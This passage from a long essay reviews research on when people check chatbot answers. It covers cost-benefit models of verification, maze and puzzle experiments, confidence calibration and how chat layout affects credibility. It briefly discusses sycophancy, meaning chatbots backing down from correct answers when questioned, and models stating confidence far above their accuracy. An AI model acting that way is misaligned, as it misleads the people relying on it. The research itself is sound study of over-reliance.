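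When people can reply to a chatbot, they may get more explanations and hear claims repeated, which should make its mistakes more convincing. But if rejecting a claim takes time and effort, as Gilbert thinks, stopping to write a question could give people a chance to reconsider. Gilbert's account therefore partly supports the opposing view that conversation protects people.

### Evidence that people are too sceptical

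People may be more prone to reject true information than to believe false information, whereas the discussion so far has treated believing too much as the main danger. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) of more than 190,000 participants. People were fairly good at telling true information from false, but they rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones. Participants in the blood-pressure experiment were similarly cautious, even about the true texts.

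These results make it hard to argue that people believe whatever they read online, but they are less informative about everyday chatbot use. Asking people whether a claim is credible encourages them to look for problems, and nobody asks this of a person who wants a quick answer from a chatbot. People may also be warier of news on social media than of an assistant that has usually been right.

People can be too sceptical on average and still become more trusting when they chat, so general scepticism doesn't rule out an effect of conversation. If conversation makes people more likely to accept right and wrong answers by the same amount, and the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, they will accept nine extra right answers for each extra wrong one.

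## The view that evidence, stakes and habits matter more than format

Accepting nine extra right answers for each extra wrong one may be worthwhile, depending on how much harm the wrong one does. This suggests a third view, that whether an answer comes in a chat or on a page makes little difference in itself. The view has three versions, any of which could be right without the others. In the first, stakes matter, and people check an answer when checking seems worth the trouble. In the second, evidence matters, and people respond to the facts they get and not to the conversation around them. In the third, habits matter, and some people check everything while others check nothing.

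### Weighing the cost of a check

The cost-benefit form of this view borrows from biology. An animal looking for food has to decide which prey to chase and when to leave a patch of ground for a better one. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, argue that people looking for information face similar choices. They measure success by the value a person gains divided by the time spent finding and using sources. The value depends on what the person needs the information for, so a fact worth an hour's search to one reader can be useless to another.

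One result of their analysis is that people should ignore items that aren't worth the time they take, such as junk mail, however many arrive. Likewise, someone who gets a hundred trivial answers a day from a chatbot has no more reason to check each one than someone who gets only one.

Applied to a chatbot's answer, the idea is that a person checks when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking, including time and effort.

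Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that their ticket is also valid on an earlier train. If the chatbot is wrong, they will have to buy a new ticket for £50. Suppose also that such answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, and that reading the train company's rules would reveal 80 percent of these errors. Checking the rules is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £50 = £2. A traveller who values their time at £12 an hour should check if it takes less than ten minutes, and otherwise should accept the chatbot's answer. If the mistake would cost £5,000, the same check would be worth £200.

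*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this choice, in which a worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong. If redoing it takes £10 worth of effort and succeeds 75 percent of the time, a check that would have been worth £2 is worth only 0.05 × 0.8 × (0.75 × £50 − £10) = £1.10. The model also has sharp thresholds, so a slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to accept all of it.

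### When it is reasonable not to check

A traveller who skips a check that costs £3 and would prevent an expected loss of £2 is making a sensible choice. One time in twenty they will accept a wrong answer, which counts as over-reliance, but this doesn't show that they were careless or that the chat layout made them less wary. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly point out that people have limited time and attention, and may rely on a model's answer when a task demands more than they can spare.

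An amount of checking that is reasonable for the person doing it may still be too little for others. Huang and colleagues show that workers with no psychological biases can rationally check less than their employer would want, because the two don't bear the same losses. If a mistake costs the firm £5,000 but only causes the employee embarrassment they would pay £50 to avoid, the employee will skip checks that the firm would gladly pay for.

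Skipping a check also stops being reasonable when people underestimate p, the likelihood of an error, because they then expect a smaller loss than they actually face. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that because LLMs can attempt almost anything, they may create an illusion of competence in everything. Someone who finds a chatbot excellent at drafting emails might assume that it knows the ticket rules just as well.

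Even a user who knows a chatbot's average error rate can misjudge when to check its answers. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a "blind" user, who must decide whether to rely on an AI without knowing how reliable it is on the task at hand. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 90 are easy ones with a 1 percent chance of error and 10 are hard ones with a 41 percent chance, which makes the average 5 percent. If each check costs £3 and the other figures are the same as for the train ticket, a user who knows only the average will never check, because the average check is worth only £2. But a check on a hard question is worth £16.40, so a user who could tell which questions were hard would check those ten and save £134 overall. On this view, people mainly need help seeing which answers are risky, and a chat could give that help just as well as a page could.

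### Mazes, bonuses and imaginary diseases

The best-known test of the cost-benefit form is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists an estimate for each ingredient as its explanation, a person checking it has to do as much estimating as they would without the AI.

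In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80 percent of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants could accept or reject the suggestion, but they couldn't ask the AI anything.

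The results mostly fit the inequality:

- Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, where they could check with little effort.
- Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones.
- Written routes, which are tedious to follow, led to more over-reliance than highlighted ones.
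- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

In a small extra test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake easy to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an easier version of the task. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of a possible 100, for highlighted routes than for written ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

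Explanations work well for mazes because a wrong route has to cross a wall, which anyone can recognise. An invented birthday contains no such visible error, so asking a chatbot for its reasons may be easy but reveal little. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and that the stakes were low.

Higher stakes don't always help people reject an AI's mistakes. In Johnson (2025), *Raising the Stakes*, 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some thought the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while others thought it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. The high-stakes group spent longer on each decision but accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. When their own first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, the typical high-stakes participant kept it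 33 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the low-stakes group, though this last difference fell just short of statistical significance.

This result is consistent with the inequality, because the participants put in more effort when more was at stake. Their effort may have failed because the diagnoses were hard and they had no good way to find the AI's errors, meaning that d was low. But that doesn't explain why they did worse. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they are unsure of themselves or want to share the responsibility. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), however, people who could earn money for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when advice was available. Money seems to make people try harder, but whether they make fewer mistakes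 depends on whether they have a better option than trusting the AI.

A more general weakness is that researchers rarely know what values people have in mind for p, d, L and c, so they can explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable values afterwards. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's sources about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent, and they did so even less on other platforms. Although a click takes only a moment, people may have had good reason not to check, because reading the source takes longer and participants in a study lose little if the answer is wrong.

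To test the cost-benefit form properly, researchers have to change one of the four quantities and see whether people check more or less often. If people checked no more often when checking became much easier or mistakes had much worse consequences, that would be strong evidence against it. It would also count against it if people who gave the same estimates of all four quantities still checked less in a chat than when reading a page.

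### Conversation as a way of delivering facts

A chatbot can write several paragraphs of relevant facts in a few seconds, and several more in reply to a follow-up question. According to the informational form of the view, this is why conversations with chatbots change people's minds, and a page with the same facts should be just as persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that the number of claims a persuader makes matters. People discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human, and some of the humans were champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It also wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation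 fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of checkable claims they made.

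Many of the "relevant facts" were false, which makes these results less reassuring. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people hardly noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If this holds for everyday questions, a chatbot that defends a mistake may convince people simply by making many claims.

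Everyone in these experiments took part in a conversation, so the results don't show that a written page would have worked as well. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides more direct support. It found that, in dialogues about conspiracy theories, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full exchange.

Tailoring the facts to the person is important. Someone with high blood pressure may doubt that they need drugs because they feel well, or because they worry about side effects. A general web page may not address their reason, but a chatbot can ask what it is. So even if only the facts persuade, conversation may be the most practical way to find out which facts a person needs.

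The informational form would be wrong if people given the same facts believed them more in a chat than on a page. The blood-pressure experiment is weak evidence of such a difference, because its chats and articles also differed in other ways.

### People who check and people who don't

Perhaps the same people who question a chatbot also look up what they read in newspapers, and the rest do neither. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked participants' browsers in an experiment and found that some always checked a chatbot's answers while others never did.

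This is too simple as a description of most people, though. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify its answers, and only 14 said they always do. About 39 percent said an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check, which fits the cost-benefit form better. People may exaggerate how often they check, but so many of them probably wouldn't invent a habit of checking only sometimes.

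The milder claim that people differ in how readily they check is much more plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, are more likely to over-rely on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured this trait, but it made no clear difference to how much explanations helped people in the hardest mazes. Biswas and Lin found that checking and challenging were concentrated in some of the conversations they studied. This could reflect the kind of person, but could equally reflect the subject or the quality of the answers.

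Differences between people also don't rule out an effect of format. Suppose one person checks 90 percent of what they read on web pages and another checks 30 percent, and both check 20 percentage points less in a chat. The gap between them is three times as large as the effect of the format, but the chat still makes both less careful. To defend the dispositional form, researchers would have to follow the same people across chats and pages and show that each person's rate of checking stays about the same. Large changes in people's rates with the format, the subject or the stakes would count against it.

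### The reply that format changes the calculation

People who think format matters can accept the inequality and argue that a chat changes the numbers people put into it. A friendly, human-like manner or a label showing the chatbot's confidence may make an error seem less likely, lowering the perceived p. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a high-confidence label to mean that the chatbot had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again.

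In a chat, the traveller can also check an answer by typing "Are you sure?", which takes perhaps 15 seconds, or 5p of their time at £12 an hour. Even if asking exposes only 20 percent of the chatbot's mistakes, it is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × £50 = 50p, so it seems well worth the time. This supports the view that conversation protects people, because a reader who wouldn't spend ten minutes on the train company's rules might still ask a quick question.

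But if the traveller thinks the chatbot would admit 80 percent of its mistakes, they will trust its reassurance too much and may skip a better check. The simple inequality also leaves out the effect of sycophancy. Suppose the chatbot also backs down from 5 percent of its correct answers, and the traveller believes it and buys a new ticket they don't need. This adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 × £50, or about £2.38, so the quick question now does more harm than good.

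Defenders of the third view can answer that format itself causes none of this. A web page with the same friendly tone and confidence labels, and a box for asking questions, should have the same effects as the chat. This may be true, but the box would also make the page very like a chatbot. For someone choosing between an ordinary web page and a chatbot, the tone and the effort of asking depend on which they choose, so it matters little in practice whether these count as part of the format.

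## How closely people's trust follows the accuracy of AI answers

In experiments, people's trust in AI answers follows accuracy only loosely, so being able to question a chatbot could help them judge its answers. In most of these experiments, though, participants could read an AI's answer but not reply to it, so the results don't show whether questioning helps.

### Film questions the AI could not answer

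Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied what happens when an AI's answers are almost always wrong. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, usually made up an answer. Some participants had no AI. Others could press a button to see its answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. Nobody could ask the AI a follow-up question, and everyone could say they didn't know.

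Unpaid participants without AI answered "I don't know" or similar in 17 to 44 percent of their responses, depending on the experiment. With AI, only 1 to 6 percent of responses were of this kind. The share of right answers also fell, from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the three experiments that measured it. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI's inventions must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

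Confidence moved in the opposite direction. In one experiment, people also rated how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI their ratings averaged 29.6 and they got 27.6 percent of the questions right, which is close to perfect calibration. With AI the ratings averaged 75.9 and they got 10 percent right. (The comparison is rough, because the ratings include questions that people declined to answer.)

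In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table gives the results for the 843 people in one of these experiments, who saw a reminder of the rules with every question. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
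| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, unpaid | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI, unpaid | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, paid | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, paid | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Paid participants asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" responses less when AI was available, but they found no significant difference in any of the three experiments. Paid participants with AI still answered far too often. Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. I estimate from the table that they would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI and nothing for someone who always said "I don't know".

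Participants with AI seem to have mostly copied its answers. In all but the first experiment, they saw one of three stored answers to each question, and the researchers would probably have marked 2 of the 18 stored answers correct (a green turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, for example). Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11 percent, close to what unpaid participants scored.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on advice this bad can't be sensible delegation. But participants didn't know it was bad, and they may have had good experiences with better chatbots. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to three well-known models, which got most of them right, though all three failed to name the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people can't recognise invented answers than that they are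 foolish to trust chatbots.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Testing whether people can tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones requires a mixture of both. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans such a mixture. The answers were to exam and trivia questions, came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and usually included an explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, but couldn't ask the model anything. For comparison, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which ordinary users don't see.

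They measured discernment with a statistic called the AUC:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were wrong, but most of that information did not reach the participants.

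Calibration was poor too. To measure it, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands, such as all those between 80 and 90 percent, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's confidence in the answers differed from the answers' actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. On the exam questions, people were mostly too confident. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers' accuracy than those who didn't.

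The longer an explanation was, the more confident people were in the answer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of the model's confidence. The AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. This supports the worry that asking a chatbot for more detail can make its mistakes more convincing.

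People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's wording matched its confidence, with tentative wording for answers that were less certain. They still didn't answer more exam questions correctly, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A reader whose question casts doubt on a chatbot's answer may have the same difficulty, unless the reply also gives the correct one.

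These models are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence of current models still exceeds their accuracy on average.

### When people can chat with the AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people type whatever they liked to ChatGPT while solving seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, at random, and briefly explain each answer.

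In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71 percent when it was told to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was told to give wrong ones. People with AI opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell them apart.

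Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8 percent figure is too high as a measure of how often that happened, since many people would probably have chosen the tempting answers on their own. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

Access to ChatGPT raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77 percent, but people with access solved only about 51 percent of the puzzles. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they did not notice most of the mistakes.

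Participants could challenge ChatGPT, but the study mainly measured whether they opened the chat and whether they adopted its answer. So the results don't show whether people who questioned it did better. The hidden instructions might also have made ChatGPT defend its wrong answers more persistently than it normally would.

A later experiment with 450 people shows that discernment can improve. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92.2 against 87.6 percent), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Shaw and Nave didn't test the money and the feedback separately. The puzzles also suit careful people, because anyone can check the price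 of the ball by adding up, whereas nobody can work out what car Monica drives just by thinking. Outside the laboratory, people seldom find out straight away that a chatbot has misled them.

### Better answers and too much confidence

AI can improve people's answers but make people worse at judging how good those answers are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. On their own, people got 66 percent right and thought they had got 70 percent right. In a further experiment, participants answered and stated their confidence, then saw a model's answer and could revise both. Some also saw the model's stated confidence. The models were about as accurate as people, or slightly more accurate.

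Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy.

The models' stated confidence was misleading because it was far too high. When a model's stated confidence was 80 to 90 percent, its answer didn't make people more accurate but still made them more overconfident. A person who asks a chatbot "How sure are you?" may get a similarly inflated figure.

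### Rejecting right answers

The models mostly helped people who had been unsure. People whose initial confidence was above the median barely changed in accuracy or overconfidence. This may have been sensible even though it looks like under-reliance, since people who felt completely sure were right 81 percent of the time, more often than the models were on average.

Overruling an AI can also make people's answers less accurate. In the exam experiments, participants chose a different answer from the model's 18 percent of the time. They were right in 33 percent of these cases and the model was right in 39 percent, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's advice rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. Perhaps people defer more readily about an obscure film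 than about a review because they feel able to judge a review for themselves.

Ibrahim and colleagues give two general reasons for under-reliance: people overestimate their own abilities, and they distrust machines that have made mistakes before. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If it applied strongly to chatbots, one invented answer might lead a user to distrust many good ones.

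Many people's trust doesn't seem to follow the accuracy of AI answers closely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about "hallucinations", the usual term for plausible statements that a model makes up. Among those who used chatbots, 49 percent said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a large one. Some of the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One said it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

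Others said their trust depended on the stakes. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. This is a little confused, because a chatbot doesn't become less accurate when more depends on its answer, but it may describe a reasonable policy for deciding when to check the answer.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to the context. But they didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so their survey can't show whether people's trust matched that accuracy. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have ignored a warning, or may have already expected occasional mistakes.

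### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than it is in ordinary use. It was wrong about the films almost every time and about the puzzles roughly half the time. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the AI was wrong on 37 to 50 percent of the questions in their experiments. By comparison, the best current models get more than nine in ten easy factual questions right.

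Frequent errors give researchers enough bad advice to study, as in the hotel-review experiment. For example, a study that asks each participant six questions and aims to observe 300 responses to wrong advice would need 100 participants if the AI is wrong half the time, but 1,000 if it is wrong 5 percent of the time.

This makes it easy to misread the results. Take someone who accepts 90 of every 100 answers, regardless of whether they are right:

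| Out of 100 answers | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 0.5 |
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 85.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 9.5 |

This person has no discernment with either AI, but they accept a tenth as many errors with the better one. With the better AI, they also reject about twice as many right answers as they accept wrong ones, so under-reliance becomes the more frequent mistake. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would still accept about six errors a week, and a single one about medicine could matter more than many rejected right answers about films.

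The findings on overconfidence depend heavily on the AI's error rate. An average confidence of 76 percent was far too high for the film answers, but it would be too low for an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that people overestimate today's chatbots on everyday questions. The finding that people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones is more reliable, because the AUC compares their confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones and doesn't automatically change with the number of each. People's ability to tell them apart could still differ for easier questions, or for newer models whose mistakes are harder to spot.

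People may also accept a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Each check is less likely to find a mistake, so they have less reason to check, and someone who hasn't caught a chatbot in a mistake for weeks has had few chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked people to decide whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around anything it identified as a T. The researchers varied its accuracy from 50 to 95 percent and warned everyone that it could be wrong. Even an inaccurate AI helped when it was right, but people became less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They found it especially hard to notice a T that the AI had missed, which is a little like failing to notice that a chatbot has left out an important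 exception to a rule.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare and no AI is involved. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a similar effect among professionals who read breast screening cases. When 1 percent of the cases had cancer, they missed cancers that they found when half of the cases did.

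People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they miss fewer in total. In the image search, they missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, or 3.5 per 100 images. When 1 in 100 images contained a target, they missed 30 percent, or only 0.3 per 100 images. Likewise, a user who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is wrong 5 percent of the time accepts only 5 errors per 100 answers. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because a careful person can see a T or a tumour in an image but can't tell from an answer alone that a birthday is invented.

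Questioning a chatbot also helps less when its errors are rare. In the train-ticket example, where 5 percent of answers were wrong, asking a quick question did more harm than good because the chatbot also backed down from 5 percent of its right answers. That would still be true if it admitted 80 percent of its mistakes.

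## Whether the look of a conversation makes the same text more believable

A chat layout could make it even harder for people to tell right AI answers from wrong ones if it leads them to treat an answer as something a helpful speaker has just told them. Several research teams have tested this by showing different people the same text in different formats. In most of these experiments participants couldn't type anything, so the results show the effect of a chat's appearance, not of questioning a chatbot.

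### A page, a typing chatbot and a voice

Anderl and colleagues compared an encyclopedia page, a typed-out chat and a voice assistant in two experiments with 1,222 people. All three gave the same short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Half of the answers were accurate and the other half contained several errors. Some errors were wrong facts, which participants could catch only if they already knew the right ones. Others were contradictions, such as an answer that correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was.

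In both experiments, people who heard the answers were worse than people who read them on the page at telling accurate answers from faulty ones. This may have as much to do with listening as with conversation, because listeners can't go back over a sentence. The typed chat is a fairer comparison with the page, since both groups were reading.

The two experiments gave different results on discernment. In the first, with 556 people, discernment was not significantly worse in the chat than on the page. If the format made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. In the second, with 666 people, discernment was worse in the chat, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. A small real effect could produce both results, because it will often pass the usual 5 percent threshold in one experiment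 and miss it in another. Anderl and colleagues had also predicted the second result from the pattern in the first. Together, the experiments are moderately good evidence that people notice fewer errors in a typed-out chat than on an encyclopedia page.

A good opinion of ChatGPT doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, the answers seemed to come from Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa. In the second, half of the participants saw versions with no brand, which made no significant difference to their ratings. When Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each type of source in general, the encyclopedia came first in both experiments. Yet participants had found the individual answers more credible when they came from the chatbot or the voice assistant. How much people say they trust chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to how much they believe a particular answer.

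Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is a more likely explanation. On a 1-to-7 scale, it averaged 3.7 for the typed chat and 2.5 for the page in the first experiment, and the second experiment gave similar figures. People who felt more social presence also found the answers more credible. But the researchers didn't vary social presence separately, and they asked about it only after participants had rated all the answers, so people may have sensed an intelligent being because they found the answers convincing. The effect of format also stayed about as large after adjusting for social presence, enjoyment and ease of reading, perhaps because some of these worked in opposite directions. Participants reported about the same mental effort in every format, which is weak evidence against the idea that chat readers pay less attention.

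### When there are no mistakes to find

An experiment from the same summer seems to contradict these results. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people images of four short texts on subjects such as Canada and malware. Each person saw all four either in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text, and could not type anything. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats, and competence ratings were almost identical.

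The researchers had checked the ChatGPT texts and found no major mistakes, and the rest came from Wikipedia. So the experiment shows that people find accurate text about equally credible in these three formats, but it can't show whether a chat makes errors harder to spot, which Anderl and colleagues measured.

Anderl and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, which is that a still image makes ChatGPT's conversational nature less obvious than a video does. The health-text experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero counts against this, because its chats were also still images, yet they made the false texts more credible. The format made no significant difference for the true texts, which matches what Huschens and colleagues found. The absence of errors in the texts Huschens and colleagues used therefore explains their result better than the use of still images does.

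Huschens and colleagues also varied who had written the texts, separately from how they looked. Each person read two texts by ChatGPT and two from Wikipedia, all in the same format. People found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging and read it slightly faster, but they didn't rate it as more competent or trustworthy. So text that is easier to read doesn't always seem more credible, at least when people have little reason to doubt it.

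### Conversation or AI

People may find false claims more believable in a ChatGPT window because it looks like a conversation or because they trust AI. The health experiment suggests that the conversational look is the reason, because participants found the false texts even more credible as posts by forum users than as chats. Those who often used LLMs also found the chats no more credible than those who rarely used them did.

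This reading has some problems. The forum page showed a username that suggested health expertise, so people may have thought they were reading a doctor's advice. There was also no plain-text version for comparison, so perhaps the news article made people more skeptical and the chat and forum had no effect. The sample consisted largely of young Polish women, many of them students, and they judged only two false claims. The false texts scored below 3, the middle of the scale, even on the forum, so the average participant didn't believe them in any format. It is more accurate to say that the chat made people less sure that a false claim was false.

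An experiment about sunscreen separates the two explanations more clearly. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 1,059 people in Germany the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. It came from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a human scientist on an online service called Science Chat. With both sources, the text either appeared gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, or all at once under headings. Participants only watched the chat or read the text.

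In this experiment, participants rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, and they also found the scientist's information more credible. They rated both sources as more objective, trustworthy and credible when the text unfolded as a chat. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would seem more trustworthy than the scientist, because people think of machines as objective, and that the unfolding chat would make both sources seem less objective. These results fit the finding that false claims were more credible on a forum than in a ChatGPT window.

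All of the sunscreen information was accurate, so the extra credibility did no harm and might have helped someone who would otherwise have rejected good advice. The experiment doesn't show whether a mistake would have gained as much credibility.

### Watching an answer appear

The two sunscreen displays differed in layout as well as timing, so either could have caused the effect. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides strong evidence that timing matters. It studies compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a visitor asked a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer or showed the stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored answers filled the screen in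 a fraction of a second.

The researchers found 265 texts that visitors had seen appear both gradually and all at once. Leaving out ties, the same text won an average of 57 percent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Visitors who gave reasons for their votes more often called the same text incorrect or superficial when it appeared all at once. The website's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage.

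Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People may think that more work went into an answer they can watch being written, or they may find text easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. But among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer than usual for their length won no more votes than the rest. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. A slow chatbot may therefore get fewer questions, including ones that would expose a mistake.

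This experiment was more realistic than the others because people were asking their own questions in everyday use. But people can choose the better of two answers without believing it, and the votes don't show whether gradual display helped wrong answers more than right ones. The effect may also be smaller in an ordinary chat, where no second answer appears alongside to make an instant one look odd.

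### A friendlier manner

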